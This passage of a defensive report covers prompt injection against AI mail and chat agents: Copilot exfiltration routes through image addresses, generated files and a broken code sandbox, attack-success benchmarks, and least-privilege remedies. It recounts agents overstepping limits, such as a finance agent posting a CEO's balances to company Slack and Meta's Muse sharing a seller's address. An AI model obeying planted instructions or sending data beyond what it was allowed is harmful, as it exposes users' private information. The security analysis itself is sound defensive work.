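### ReLeak: three more routes

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new zero-click ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. They came from Cato AI Labs, the team that had found EchoLeak at Aim Security before Cato Networks bought the company in September 2025. Like EchoLeak, all three began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. According to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), the employee did not have to open the email, click a link or approve anything.

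One route again used Bing. Copilot put confidential information into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing's servers passed the information on. Unlike SearchLeak, ReLeak did not need a click to start this process.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The email made Copilot save a file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers then fetched the link during their routine background processing of new files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Antipov reports that in the researchers' tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. An employee who watched the whole conversation would therefore not have seen the leak.

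The third route used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run small Python programs. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation described as having no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score was initially 7.4 and later rose to 8.6.

Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft's fixes came on 17 September for the code interpreter, 11 November for the generated files and 15 November for Bing, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Even counting from 20 August, the file route stayed open for 83 days and the Bing route for 87. Microsoft made these fixes on its servers too, so customers had nothing to install.

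Copilot did more than read in two of these attacks. It created a file in one and ran code in the other. A digest agent that can do neither would not have had those weaknesses. Each ability is a possible outbound channel until someone has checked what other software does with the result. Employees and administrators may still regard both as internal, because a new file stays in the user's own storage and a calculation produces only a number.

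The researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts. Attackers can automate the same search, which makes it easier to look for any route that remains after a fix.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. But companies would have had trouble detecting such an attack themselves, because their firewalls would have recorded nothing unusual. In the image routes, the employee's browser contacted only a Microsoft domain, and in the file route, the request came from Microsoft's servers. Microsoft can see that traffic, so its statement about EchoLeak is better evidence than the absence of customer complaints.

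### Did the fixes remove the weakness?

| Attack | What the user did | What carried the data out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked an ordinary question | An image request relayed by Teams | By 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked one link | An image request relayed by Bing | By 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Asked an ordinary question | An image request relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 |
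| ReLeak, files | Asked an ordinary question | Background processing of a new file | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Asked an ordinary question | A program in Copilot's sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

Microsoft's fixes stopped the attacks researchers had reported, but Copilot continued to follow outsiders' instructions. Varonis notes that its attack, SearchLeak, worked only if every step succeeded. Microsoft could therefore stop it by fixing a single step, and an attacker could reuse the others.

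Bing is the clearest example. It was on the list of allowed image domains that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis used it as a relay in 2026 and advised companies to check any allowed domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. Cato then reported a Bing relay that Microsoft did not close until five months after SearchLeak became public. Antipov calls the two channels similar, so Cato may have used a different Bing feature. The check Varonis recommended should have covered it too.

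Attacks that put instructions in a link have also recurred. Varonis first used the method against the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked in the business version. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, another Varonis attack that used malicious links. Other flaws have no memorable name, such as the one recorded in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 7 May.

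This history is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in July 2025 that it responds to a report by protecting against the whole class of problem, including variants. The company had done some of this. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, it blocked that method and then certain untrusted links. But Copilot was also gaining new abilities, including writing files and running code, which created new ways for data to leave.

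Microsoft describes indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk of language models and tries to limit both the number of successful injections and the damage they do. To prevent injections, it uses written warnings and a marking method called spotlighting, which can put random delimiters around outside text, insert a special character between its words or encode all of it. It then uses classifiers to look for the injections that remain. Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out.

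To limit the damage, Microsoft relies more on deterministic enforcement, such as access rights and code that blocks known outbound channels. Its *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine several defences. It also notes that this adds cost and delay, and that some defences will occasionally block legitimate work.

Microsoft also relies on human approval. It says a user must start or approve any Copilot action that could change content or send it out, such as sending an email. That rule would stop a planted instruction from quietly emailing a file to a stranger. But an approval rule protects only against the outbound channels its designers recognised, and this one did not stop the leaks in EchoLeak or ReLeak, where Copilot displayed an image, saved a file or ran a program without asking for approval.

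Faisal quotes Cato as saying that a year after EchoLeak "too little progress has been made". In the researchers' view, Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop any of the three ReLeak attacks. Cato sells security software for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Ravia's article on EchoLeak recommends the team's own guardrails. Still, the attacks worked, and Microsoft patched the flaws they exploited. Researchers publish the attacks that succeed, so these cases can't show how many attempts the defences stopped. Measuring that takes controlled tests, which a later section covers.

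Microsoft and its critics both accept that a model may follow a stranger's instructions, and that a product therefore has to be safe when it does. The evidence supports Cato's view of how well Microsoft has managed this so far, particularly with Bing. Closing outbound channels is still worthwhile, because each closure forces attackers to find another. A more lasting solution would keep untrusted content and private data apart, or keep both away from anything that can reach the outside. Either would change how the agent is built.

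### When the summary itself is false

Even if Microsoft closed every outbound channel, a planted instruction could still change what the employee reads. For example, three suppliers might send her offers, one of which contains a hidden instruction to describe it as the cheapest and report that the other two suppliers have withdrawn. If the digest agent follows that instruction, she could accept the offer because of a false summary. A control on outgoing data would not prevent this, because no data leaves the company.

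If a supplier's email falsely calls its offer the cheapest and the digest reports "Supplier A says its offer is the cheapest", the summary is accurate, and the employee can judge the claim by who made it. Prompt injection can remove that attribution, so that the claim appears to be the agent's own finding. It can also change how the agent describes other people's messages, which an ordinary lie cannot do. The employee may not see the injected instructions even after opening the email, because the sender can hide them in white text on a white background.

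Greshake and colleagues warned of manipulated email summaries in 2023. Since then, ordinary businesses have begun trying to influence AI assistants for marketing, which Microsoft calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health companies and a security vendor.

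Many of the links sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. When a visitor clicks the button, her own assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the summary request she expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Many assistants keep such memories between conversations. Weeks later, she might ask for a comparison of suppliers and get an answer that favours the company, without connecting it to the button.

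The problem extends beyond Microsoft's products. The study lists the address formats that make this possible for Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Perplexity and xAI's Grok, and it reports attempts against several assistants. Free tools generate the links, so a marketing department can add such a button without programming skills.

Microsoft's study is good evidence that companies want to influence summaries and recommendations, but it counted only attempts. It did not measure how many assistants stored the message or gave different advice because of it. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported earlier no longer occurred.

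Official vulnerability records are unlikely to fill that gap. Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaking data or taking an unintended action. This limit is reasonable, since any text a model reads is supposed to influence its answer, and it would be hard to distinguish persuasion from attack in every product description. But a summary that only misleads one reader may fall outside the definition, and then nobody assigns it a vulnerability number, a severity score or a date for a fix.

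Narrower permissions don't help much either, because the digest agent has to read the suppliers' emails to summarise them, and the attack needs no other access. Microsoft advises users to apply their own judgement to Copilot's answers. Employees can do that when a claim looks odd, but a well-made false summary gives them no reason to doubt it.

An employee can make some checks without reading all her mail. The program that runs the agent could attach a list of every message the model received, with the sender, subject and a link to the original. Ordinary code, not the model, should produce this list, because the EchoLeak researchers got Copilot to leave their email out of its sources. The employee could then notice that a message was missing from the digest, or that a surprising claim came from a sender she doesn't know. If her assistant has a memory, she can also look through the saved entries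 and delete any she didn't create.

Such a list would not show a wrong price or an invented withdrawal. Before she accepts an offer, she has to read all three suppliers' emails herself.

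## What changes when the agent can also post, notify or send?

Once the digest agent has its posting permission back, its mistakes reach other people. The chat service checks that the agent may post in a channel, but not whether the text belongs there, whether everyone in the channel should read it, or who originally wrote it. An agent can therefore do harm through messages it is allowed to send, sometimes without any attacker being involved.

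### The right report in the wrong channel

In early October 2026, an AI agent posted a chief executive's bank balances in his company's Slack. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells the story from a Business Insider article. Shane Mac, who runs a software company, had set up a personal "CFO" agent to report on his own accounts each month. The agent could read the accounts but not change them. Mac had told it to send its reports only to him, in "My Personal Exec Team", a chat he shared with his agents. On its first monthly run, it posted the report in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team". Mac's head of product messaged him, assuming he had meant to post the company's balance.

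*Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the post appeared under Mac's name and covered his savings and his biggest expenses of the month, including work on a home gym in a barn. When he complained, the agent replied that it would delete the post if it was still up, but deleting a post helps little once colleagues have read it.

The read-only setting kept the agent from moving any money, as intended, but it did not limit where the agent could send what it had read.

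Mac was using Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXSI (formerly SpaceXAI), which lets one person run several agents, called Bots. He had connected his work Slack for one of them. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* explains that connected apps are "account-wide", so every Bot a user runs can use them. This gave the finance agent access to Slack, which it did not need. SpaceXSI's Slack app also posts as the user who connected it, so the finance agent could post anywhere Mac could. If it had used a bot account that nobody had added to the executives' channel, Slack would probably have refused the post.

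*Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to a cloud computer that Mac's agents shared. A user's Bots do share one computer, with its files and signed-in browser sessions. However, SpaceXSI keeps the logins for connected apps off that computer, and all the Bots can use those logins too, so the shared Slack connection is enough to explain the post. SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* warns users: "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." Still, someone who gives agents different names and jobs could easily assume they have different access.

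The digest agent could make a similar mistake. Each morning the model writes the channel's name into its "post message" call. If the employee belongs to both "sales-team" and "sales-team-clients", the model could add one word to the name and show internal mail to customers. Slack would accept the call because she can post in both channels.

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's consumer agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and wrote "yep I'm here!" when the buyer arrived, all without Robb's knowledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report of 28 September. Robb said he had entered the address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it. In *This Meta Muse incident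 is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) reported the same day that Meta was still investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Muse had good reason to write to the buyer, who needed an address to collect the keyboard, so a rule about recipients would not have helped as much as giving Robb a chance to agree to the sale first.

### The right channel with the wrong readers

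Even if every digest reaches the intended channel, some of the channel's members may have no right to the information. The mail service checks what the employee may read and the chat service checks where the agent may post, but neither checks whether the people who will read the digest are allowed to see what it contains from the mail.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) illustrates the problem with a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer (CFO) puts an agent in a Slack channel and gives it her own access. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent retrieves budget spreadsheets and executive salary schedules, which the CFO is allowed to open. It then answers in the channel, revealing the chief executive's salary to everyone there.

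The scenario is invented, but companies already use agents this way. According to SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), the company's shared Bots brief account teams each morning, and a team can invite a Bot to a Slack channel where everyone sees its responses.

The digest agent can expose information without anyone asking a question. The employee's mail might include a job candidate's salary demand, a colleague's sick note and a complaint about someone in the channel. The model has to decide which of these the team should see, and it may have no information about who is on the team. The channel's readers also change. A manager might add a contractor a year after the employee set up the digest, and new members can often read old posts.

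### Links that the chat service opens by itself

A post can also leak data to someone who is not in the channel. When a message contains a link, Slack fetches the page to show a preview with a title and image, which developers call "unfurling". If the link's address contains private data, the fetch sends that data to the site's server, as with the image addresses in EchoLeak.

In July 2025, Johann Rehberger reported this weakness in a Slack MCP server that Anthropic had published as a reference example for developers. *Security Advisory*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the server as popular but no longer maintained. If the digest agent used it, a planted email could make the model add a link whose address contained private data to the digest. The agent would then post to the correct channel, Slack's preview software would request the address without anyone clicking the link, and the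 attacker would find the data in the site's log.

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in its vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-34072* (2025). VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists all default deployments as affected. Kolhe reports that Anthropic archived the server without patching it, so any company still running it has to fix the flaw itself.

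More than ten months earlier, in August 2024, Willison (2024) had passed on a simple precaution from Rehberger, that apps posting to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages. But turning them off in one app does not protect other agents and chat services. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, an agent people can talk to through chat apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. A company therefore has to test each pairing of agent and chat service that it uses.

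### A stranger's words under a colleague's name

Heaton describes a phishing email, found by the security company Barracuda, that contained instructions invisible to a human reader. They were meant to make an AI assistant summarising the email add a fake priority task, which was to change a supplier's bank details.

In the employee's mailbox, an email like this comes with clues, such as an unfamiliar address or a warning that the sender is outside the company. The digest could reduce it to the line "Priority: update the supplier's bank details". If the agent posts through the employee's account, that line appears under her name, and a colleague in accounts who would ignore a stranger's email might well act on it. Unlike the employee, her colleagues can't open the original message to check a line that looks odd, because it is in her mailbox.

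The summary has lost its provenance, the record of where its contents came from. This can also happen without an attacker. If a supplier writes "we have agreed a 5% increase" when nobody has agreed, an agent that summarises the message carelessly may report the increase as settled.

Other agents may also read the channel and act on what they find. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) promotes Bots that notice work that needs doing and offer to do it. In an example from the launch, Research Bot asks the marketing team in a Slack thread to work feedback into some advertisements, and brings in Copy Bot, which makes the first attempt. This is convenient, but if the feedback came from customers' emails, Copy Bot would receive text written by outsiders as a request from a teammate.

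When a Bot reads mail sent to its own address, SpaceXSI marks each message as coming from the user or from someone else, and instructions in an email never count as the user's permission. But if the Bot then summarises a stranger's email and posts the summary through the user's Slack account, a second agent that reads the channel will see a message from the user, unless the software keeps the original mark with the text.

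In 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed that a post in a public channel could make Slack's own assistant leak data from private channels the attacker had not joined. The attacker needed access to the company's Slack. A digest agent that copies instructions from mail into a channel would remove that requirement for anyone who knows the employee's email address.

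#### How instructions could spread between agents

A planted instruction can spread further if it also tells each agent to pass it on. Greshake and colleagues described this risk in 2023. In their example, an email assistant reads a planted message and forwards it to the user's contacts, whose own assistants then read it.

Whether such an instruction spreads or dies out depends on how many other agents read each message and what share of them obey and repeat it. If twenty agents read each post and 10% of them repeat the instruction, each affected agent affects two more on average, so the number of newly affected agents doubles at every step. With five readers, the average is only 0.5 and the spread soon stops. The instruction therefore spreads faster in channels that many agents monitor. Summarising slows it down because a summary often drops the exact wording that made the instruction work.

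This calculation treats the agents as independent, which is optimistic for a company whose agents all run on the same model. An instruction that works on one will probably work on most of the others.

### What the remedies cost

Four fairly simple changes would make the digest agent's posts safer, but each deals with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
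|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed channel | Posts in the wrong place | Everything inside a post that reaches the right place | Little for a digest, but too restrictive for agents that write to new people |
| Plain text without links | Leaks through previews and clicks | Confidential or false statements in the text | Readers cannot open documents from the digest |
| A check on the audience | Disclosure to members who lack access | False statements, and data that everyone may see but outsiders may not | Removes most of a digest of personal mail |
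| A visible mark of source | Some mistaken trust in outsiders' claims | Readers and agents that ignore the mark | A longer digest, and more work for the program |

To restrict the agent to one channel, the developer stores that channel's ID in the program and lets the model write only the text of the post. Telling the agent where to post is a much weaker safeguard, as Mac found after telling his agent to report only to him. The developer also has to remove any other tool that can post, including those the agent gets through shared connections. Mac went further and disconnected his agents from Google, his calendars, banking and payments, which removed most of the risk but also most of the agents' usefulness.

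Agents that write to customers can't work with a fixed list of recipients. SpaceXSI uses a different limit for its Bots' own email address, where an email from a scheduled task stays a draft until the user presses Send. The user would also catch a wrong address at this step, provided they read it.

Turning off link previews removes only a title and a picture, so there is little reason to leave them on for an agent's posts. But a colleague can still click a link, and the click sends the same data to the attacker. Removing all web addresses prevents this. Allowing only trusted domains keeps some links but protects less, as the Copilot leaks showed. The program could instead add its own link from each line of the digest to the original email. Only the employee could open these links, but she could use them to answer a colleague's question quickly.

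The audience check is the most ambitious of the four. Kolhe proposes that software should identify everyone who will see an answer before the agent retrieves anything, then let the agent fetch only items that all of them are allowed to open. In the salary example, the agent would never receive the salary schedules, so it couldn't reveal them by mistake. But the method depends on accurate permissions. If someone has accidentally shared the schedules with the whole company, the check will let the agent fetch them.

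The check also works much better for files than for mail. Nobody else in the channel can open the employee's mailbox, so a strict check would leave only the messages that every member had also received. The digest is meant to tell the team things it doesn't already know, and those messages wouldn't. For mail, the employee has to decide what she is willing to share, perhaps by limiting the digest to messages from certain customers or to a shared project address.

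Kolhe also presents EchoLeak, the Slack preview flaw and two other attacks as failures to check an answer's recipients, which stretches the idea too far. In the preview attack, every member of the channel might be allowed to see the data, so checking their permissions would not stop Slack from sending it to the attacker. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing this kind of access.

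Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, has a simpler version of the audience check. According to Anthropic, administrators can give each channel its own credentials, and scheduled tasks such as a daily digest run with the channel's access rather than their creator's. A colleague's private mailbox would therefore stay out of a scheduled digest unless someone had connected it for the channel. But the administrator has to judge whether everyone in the channel should have the access it is given. Anthropic warns that anyone in a channel can use the connected account through Claude, and advises administrators to create a dedicated account for Claude instead of connecting their own.

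Each line of the digest can show its source with the words "from an outside sender" and an email address. Ordinary code, not the model, should add these, and it has to track which email each line came from. One way to do this is to have the model summarise each email separately, which also prevents an instruction in one email from changing the summary of another. This takes more calls to the model, and the model can no longer connect three customers' reports of the same fault. Labels that stay with data as it passes between programs, which a later section covers, could give a second agent the same information about sources.

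Posting from the agent's own account also helps, because colleagues can see that the employee didn't write the digest herself, though they still can't tell who supplied the facts. For payments and bank details, Heaton recommends a firm rule that nobody acts on an assistant's suggestion without checking the original message. A colleague in accounts who sees a line about either in the digest would have to ask the employee to open the email, and then call the supplier on a number the company already has.

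## How often do hidden instructions succeed against current agents?

Attacks such as EchoLeak show that planted instructions can work, but a company deciding whether to run the digest agent also needs to know how often they succeed. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Rates in tests from 2026 range from 0% to 91%, and the same model had rates of 0%, 2% and 10% in different tests.

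### How testers measure success

To test the digest agent, a researcher can place a hostile email among the unread messages and give the agent its usual task. The email contains an instruction to do something specific, such as put a login code into a link in the digest. The researcher then checks whether the code appears in the link.

Small choices in this set-up can greatly change the success rate. A goal close to the agent's normal work, such as adding a false line to the digest, is probably easier to achieve than one that requires an unrelated tool. The rate also depends on what counts as success. In a public contest held by the security company Gray Swan, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. More attacks would probably have counted if the action alone had been enough. Testers also need to record how well the agent does its job, because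 an agent that refuses to read any mail has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless.

Success rates can also be calculated per attempt or per scenario. Suppose a researcher tries ten attacks in each of 100 scenarios, and exactly one attack works in each of ten scenarios and none work in the rest. The success rate is 1% per attempt (10 of 1,000) but 10% per scenario (10 of 100).

### One attempt or a hundred

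An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone who sent the digest agent one hostile email each working day would make 100 attempts in about five months. An attacker who doesn't care whose mailbox leaks could send one email to each of 200 employees with the same agent in a single morning and have an 87% chance of at least one success.

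But attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 scenarios, and the attack always succeeds in one of them and never in the other 99. Repeating the attack 100 times still succeeds in only 1% of scenarios. Real agents fall between this case and full independence, so simple repetition usually achieves less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than simple repetition, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

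Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some scenarios evidently resisted everything the testers tried, but in most scenarios at least one of 100 attempts succeeded.

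An agent's environment can affect whether hidden instructions succeed more than the number of attempts does. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document in which Anthropic publishes the model's test results), attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

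A stranger who emails the digest agent normally can't see its answer, which makes it harder to learn from failed attempts. But the attacker may be able to buy the same product, practise on their own mailbox and send the victim only the email that worked. The success rate after many attempts is then a better guide to the risk than the rate for one attempt.

### The tests closest to office work

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024, was a model for many later tests. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite with mail, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. It combines these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. In a typical office test, the user asks about one message while another contains an instruction to forward a security code to a stranger.

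Ordinary code then examines the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. This means no second model has to judge the result, and checking both tasks exposes defences that stop attacks only by making the agent useless. Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare agent designs, but its tasks are public, so they can end up in new models' training data. Gray Swan keeps its own benchmark items private for that reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests.

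LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft ran with the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich, used a setup closer to the digest agent. It opened in December 2024 and continued into 2025. Entrants sent emails to a simulated mail assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user had not requested, with the content and address they chose. The organisers protected the assistant with several defences, including spotlighting and classifiers.

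The organisers recorded separately whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the defence missed it, whether the assistant called the tool for sending mail, and whether the recipient and text were correct. An attack had to pass every stage, so a defence could stop it at any of them. The 839 participants made 208,095 different submissions, and the successful teams got the assistant to send the message despite its defences. The share of submissions that worked is a poor guide to a skilled attacker's chances, since entrants used many submissions to find out what failed. In general, attackers who adapt to a defence do better than fixed test sets suggest, and Christodorescu and colleagues call defences that rely on the model to spot malicious instructions brittle for this reason.

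Gray Swan's contest covered more models and more kinds of agent, including email assistants. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British and American government institutes, analysed the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

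Tests by companies that sell software for agents have found much higher rates. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), who work for StackOne, built 215 scenarios around 24 workplace services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. In these scenarios, the user hasn't made fully clear what the agent may do, and the planted text exploits that gap. Without an added guard, the attacks succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time across eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), from the security company Alice, tested eight models as office agents, and every model failed in most of the 147 scenarios.

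These companies benefit when models look unsafe, and they designed their scenarios to be difficult. But vague requests are normal in offices. "Summarise my mail and post anything the team should know" leaves the digest agent to decide what to post, and an outsider can try to influence that decision by email. The high rates are therefore a fair warning about broad instructions, though they don't predict what share of hostile emails in an ordinary inbox would succeed.

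### Figures for models in use

Claude Opus 5 has some of the best published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The browser agent's true failure rate could still be above zero, since an agent with a 2% chance of failing in each scenario would get through all 129 about 7% of the time.

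Software around the model can provide much of the protection seen in such results. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, compared with 0.5% when the safeguards were on. Safeguards helped less in the tests of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where 57.1% of attacks succeeded by the 200th attempt even with safeguards.

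OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's October scores as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. This means 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect score is the relevant one for the digest agent.

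OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores are hard to compare because the companies tested differently. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested only connectors and used only attacks it already knew, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic has used an attacker that adapts, and in November 2025 it reported a 1% success rate against Opus 4.5 as a browser agent when that attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. This is a much stronger result than 1% per attempt, but Anthropic added that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection", as quoted by WorkOS.

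PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives a better comparison because it is an outside test that runs every model under the same conditions. It takes professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and adds attacks modelled on real ones. Code checks whether the attacker achieved a serious goal, such as stealing data or installing ransomware. PromptArmor ran all the models at medium effort, a setting that limits how much they reason. It labels the results "k=5", which suggests five runs of each case, so the results may not be comparable with single-attempt rates elsewhere.

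| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Professional tasks | 10.0% (±4.2) | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Professional tasks | 10.0% (±4.2) | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
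| GPT-6 Astra | Professional tasks | 7.6% (±3.8) | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Professional tasks | 4.3% (±2.9) | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Professional tasks | 2.4% (±2.2) | PromptArmor |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Professional tasks | 50.0% (±7.1) | PromptArmor |

The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap too much for PromptArmor's test to show which is more resistant. The gap between these two models and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large to be due to chance. Moving a company's digest agent to a cheaper model could therefore make the agent several times easier to hijack, even if its permissions stay the same. PromptArmor sells AI risk assessments and advertises its benchmark's high success rates as a strength, so the ranking is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

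A newer model is not always safer. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, covers two models that preceded Anthropic's current Fable and Mythos. It points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and argues that the system card gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline.

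### From a model's score to a product's risk

These tests mostly measure whether a model obeys a planted instruction inside a test program. In a product, whether an attack succeeds also depends on the filters around the model, the tools it can use and the ways data can leave the system.

A good score for a vendor's own product may not carry over to an agent that a company builds itself. Opus 5's 0% result is for Anthropic's own browser agent. A company that connects the same model to its mail through its own program gets the model's training but may not get the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its apps.

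One review from June 2026, the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), looked at finished products. It scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how many ways an attacker can reach the agent, how much damage a hijacked agent could do, and how strong its defences are. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers the review under the subtitle "Only 11% Survive a Single Hostile Document". The 11% are the agents in a group called "Fortified Leaders", which combine a large attack surface with strong defences. The subtitle suggests that 89 of the 100 agents obeyed a hostile document, but the article doesn't describe such a test.

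The figure is therefore not an attack success rate, and the other 89% didn't all fail, because an agent that few outsiders can reach would fall outside the group however safe it was. The article calls the assessment independent but gives only its name, so readers can't judge whether the organisation behind it sells a remedy. AIRQ's scheme is still useful for comparing products, because it takes permissions into account. It rated coding agents and agents that operate a computer as the riskiest, since they read untrusted content and have broad access.

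A company can estimate a more relevant success rate by attacking its own digest agent in a test mailbox with invented data. The test should use the same model, settings, tools and filters as the real agent, and the company should repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model. The test needs many emails, because even if 300 varied attacks all failed, the company could be only about 95% confident that the success rate for attacks of that kind was below 1%.

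## How can an agent's permissions be cut to what its task needs?

Because some hostile emails may still get through, a company also has to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### Why least privilege is harder for an agent

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives an example of a task whose permissions nobody can list in advance. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. But the list includes summarizing the user's recent mail and posting the summary to Slack, which takes two more permissions. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, which would take yet another. Both Alice's request and the planted instruction reach the agent as text in an email.

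Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. They acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown beforehand. Developers tend to handle this uncertainty by granting broad permissions at the start. According to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need.

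Services also offer fewer permissions than they have operations. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted 79 methods in Gmail, each a single operation such as deleting a message, but only 10 permissions, called scopes. Outlook had 44 methods and 8 scopes. Slack divides access more finely, with 84 scopes for 247 methods, but its usual permission to send messages still lets an agent message anyone in the workspace.

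Adding more scopes would not fully limit an agent's permissions to what its task needs, according to *Beyond OAuth* (2026). A scope names a kind of operation, such as sending a message, while a task also determines details such as the recipient. If an employee says "reply to whoever sent the March invoice", the permitted recipient depends on what the agent finds in the mailbox, so no service can define a scope for it in advance.

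### The digest agent before and after

The digest agent does the same task every day, so an administrator can work out its limits once. The table compares the kind of broad permissions companies often grant with permissions that fit the task.

| What is limited | Broad grant | Narrow grant | What enforces the narrow limit |
|---|---|---|---|
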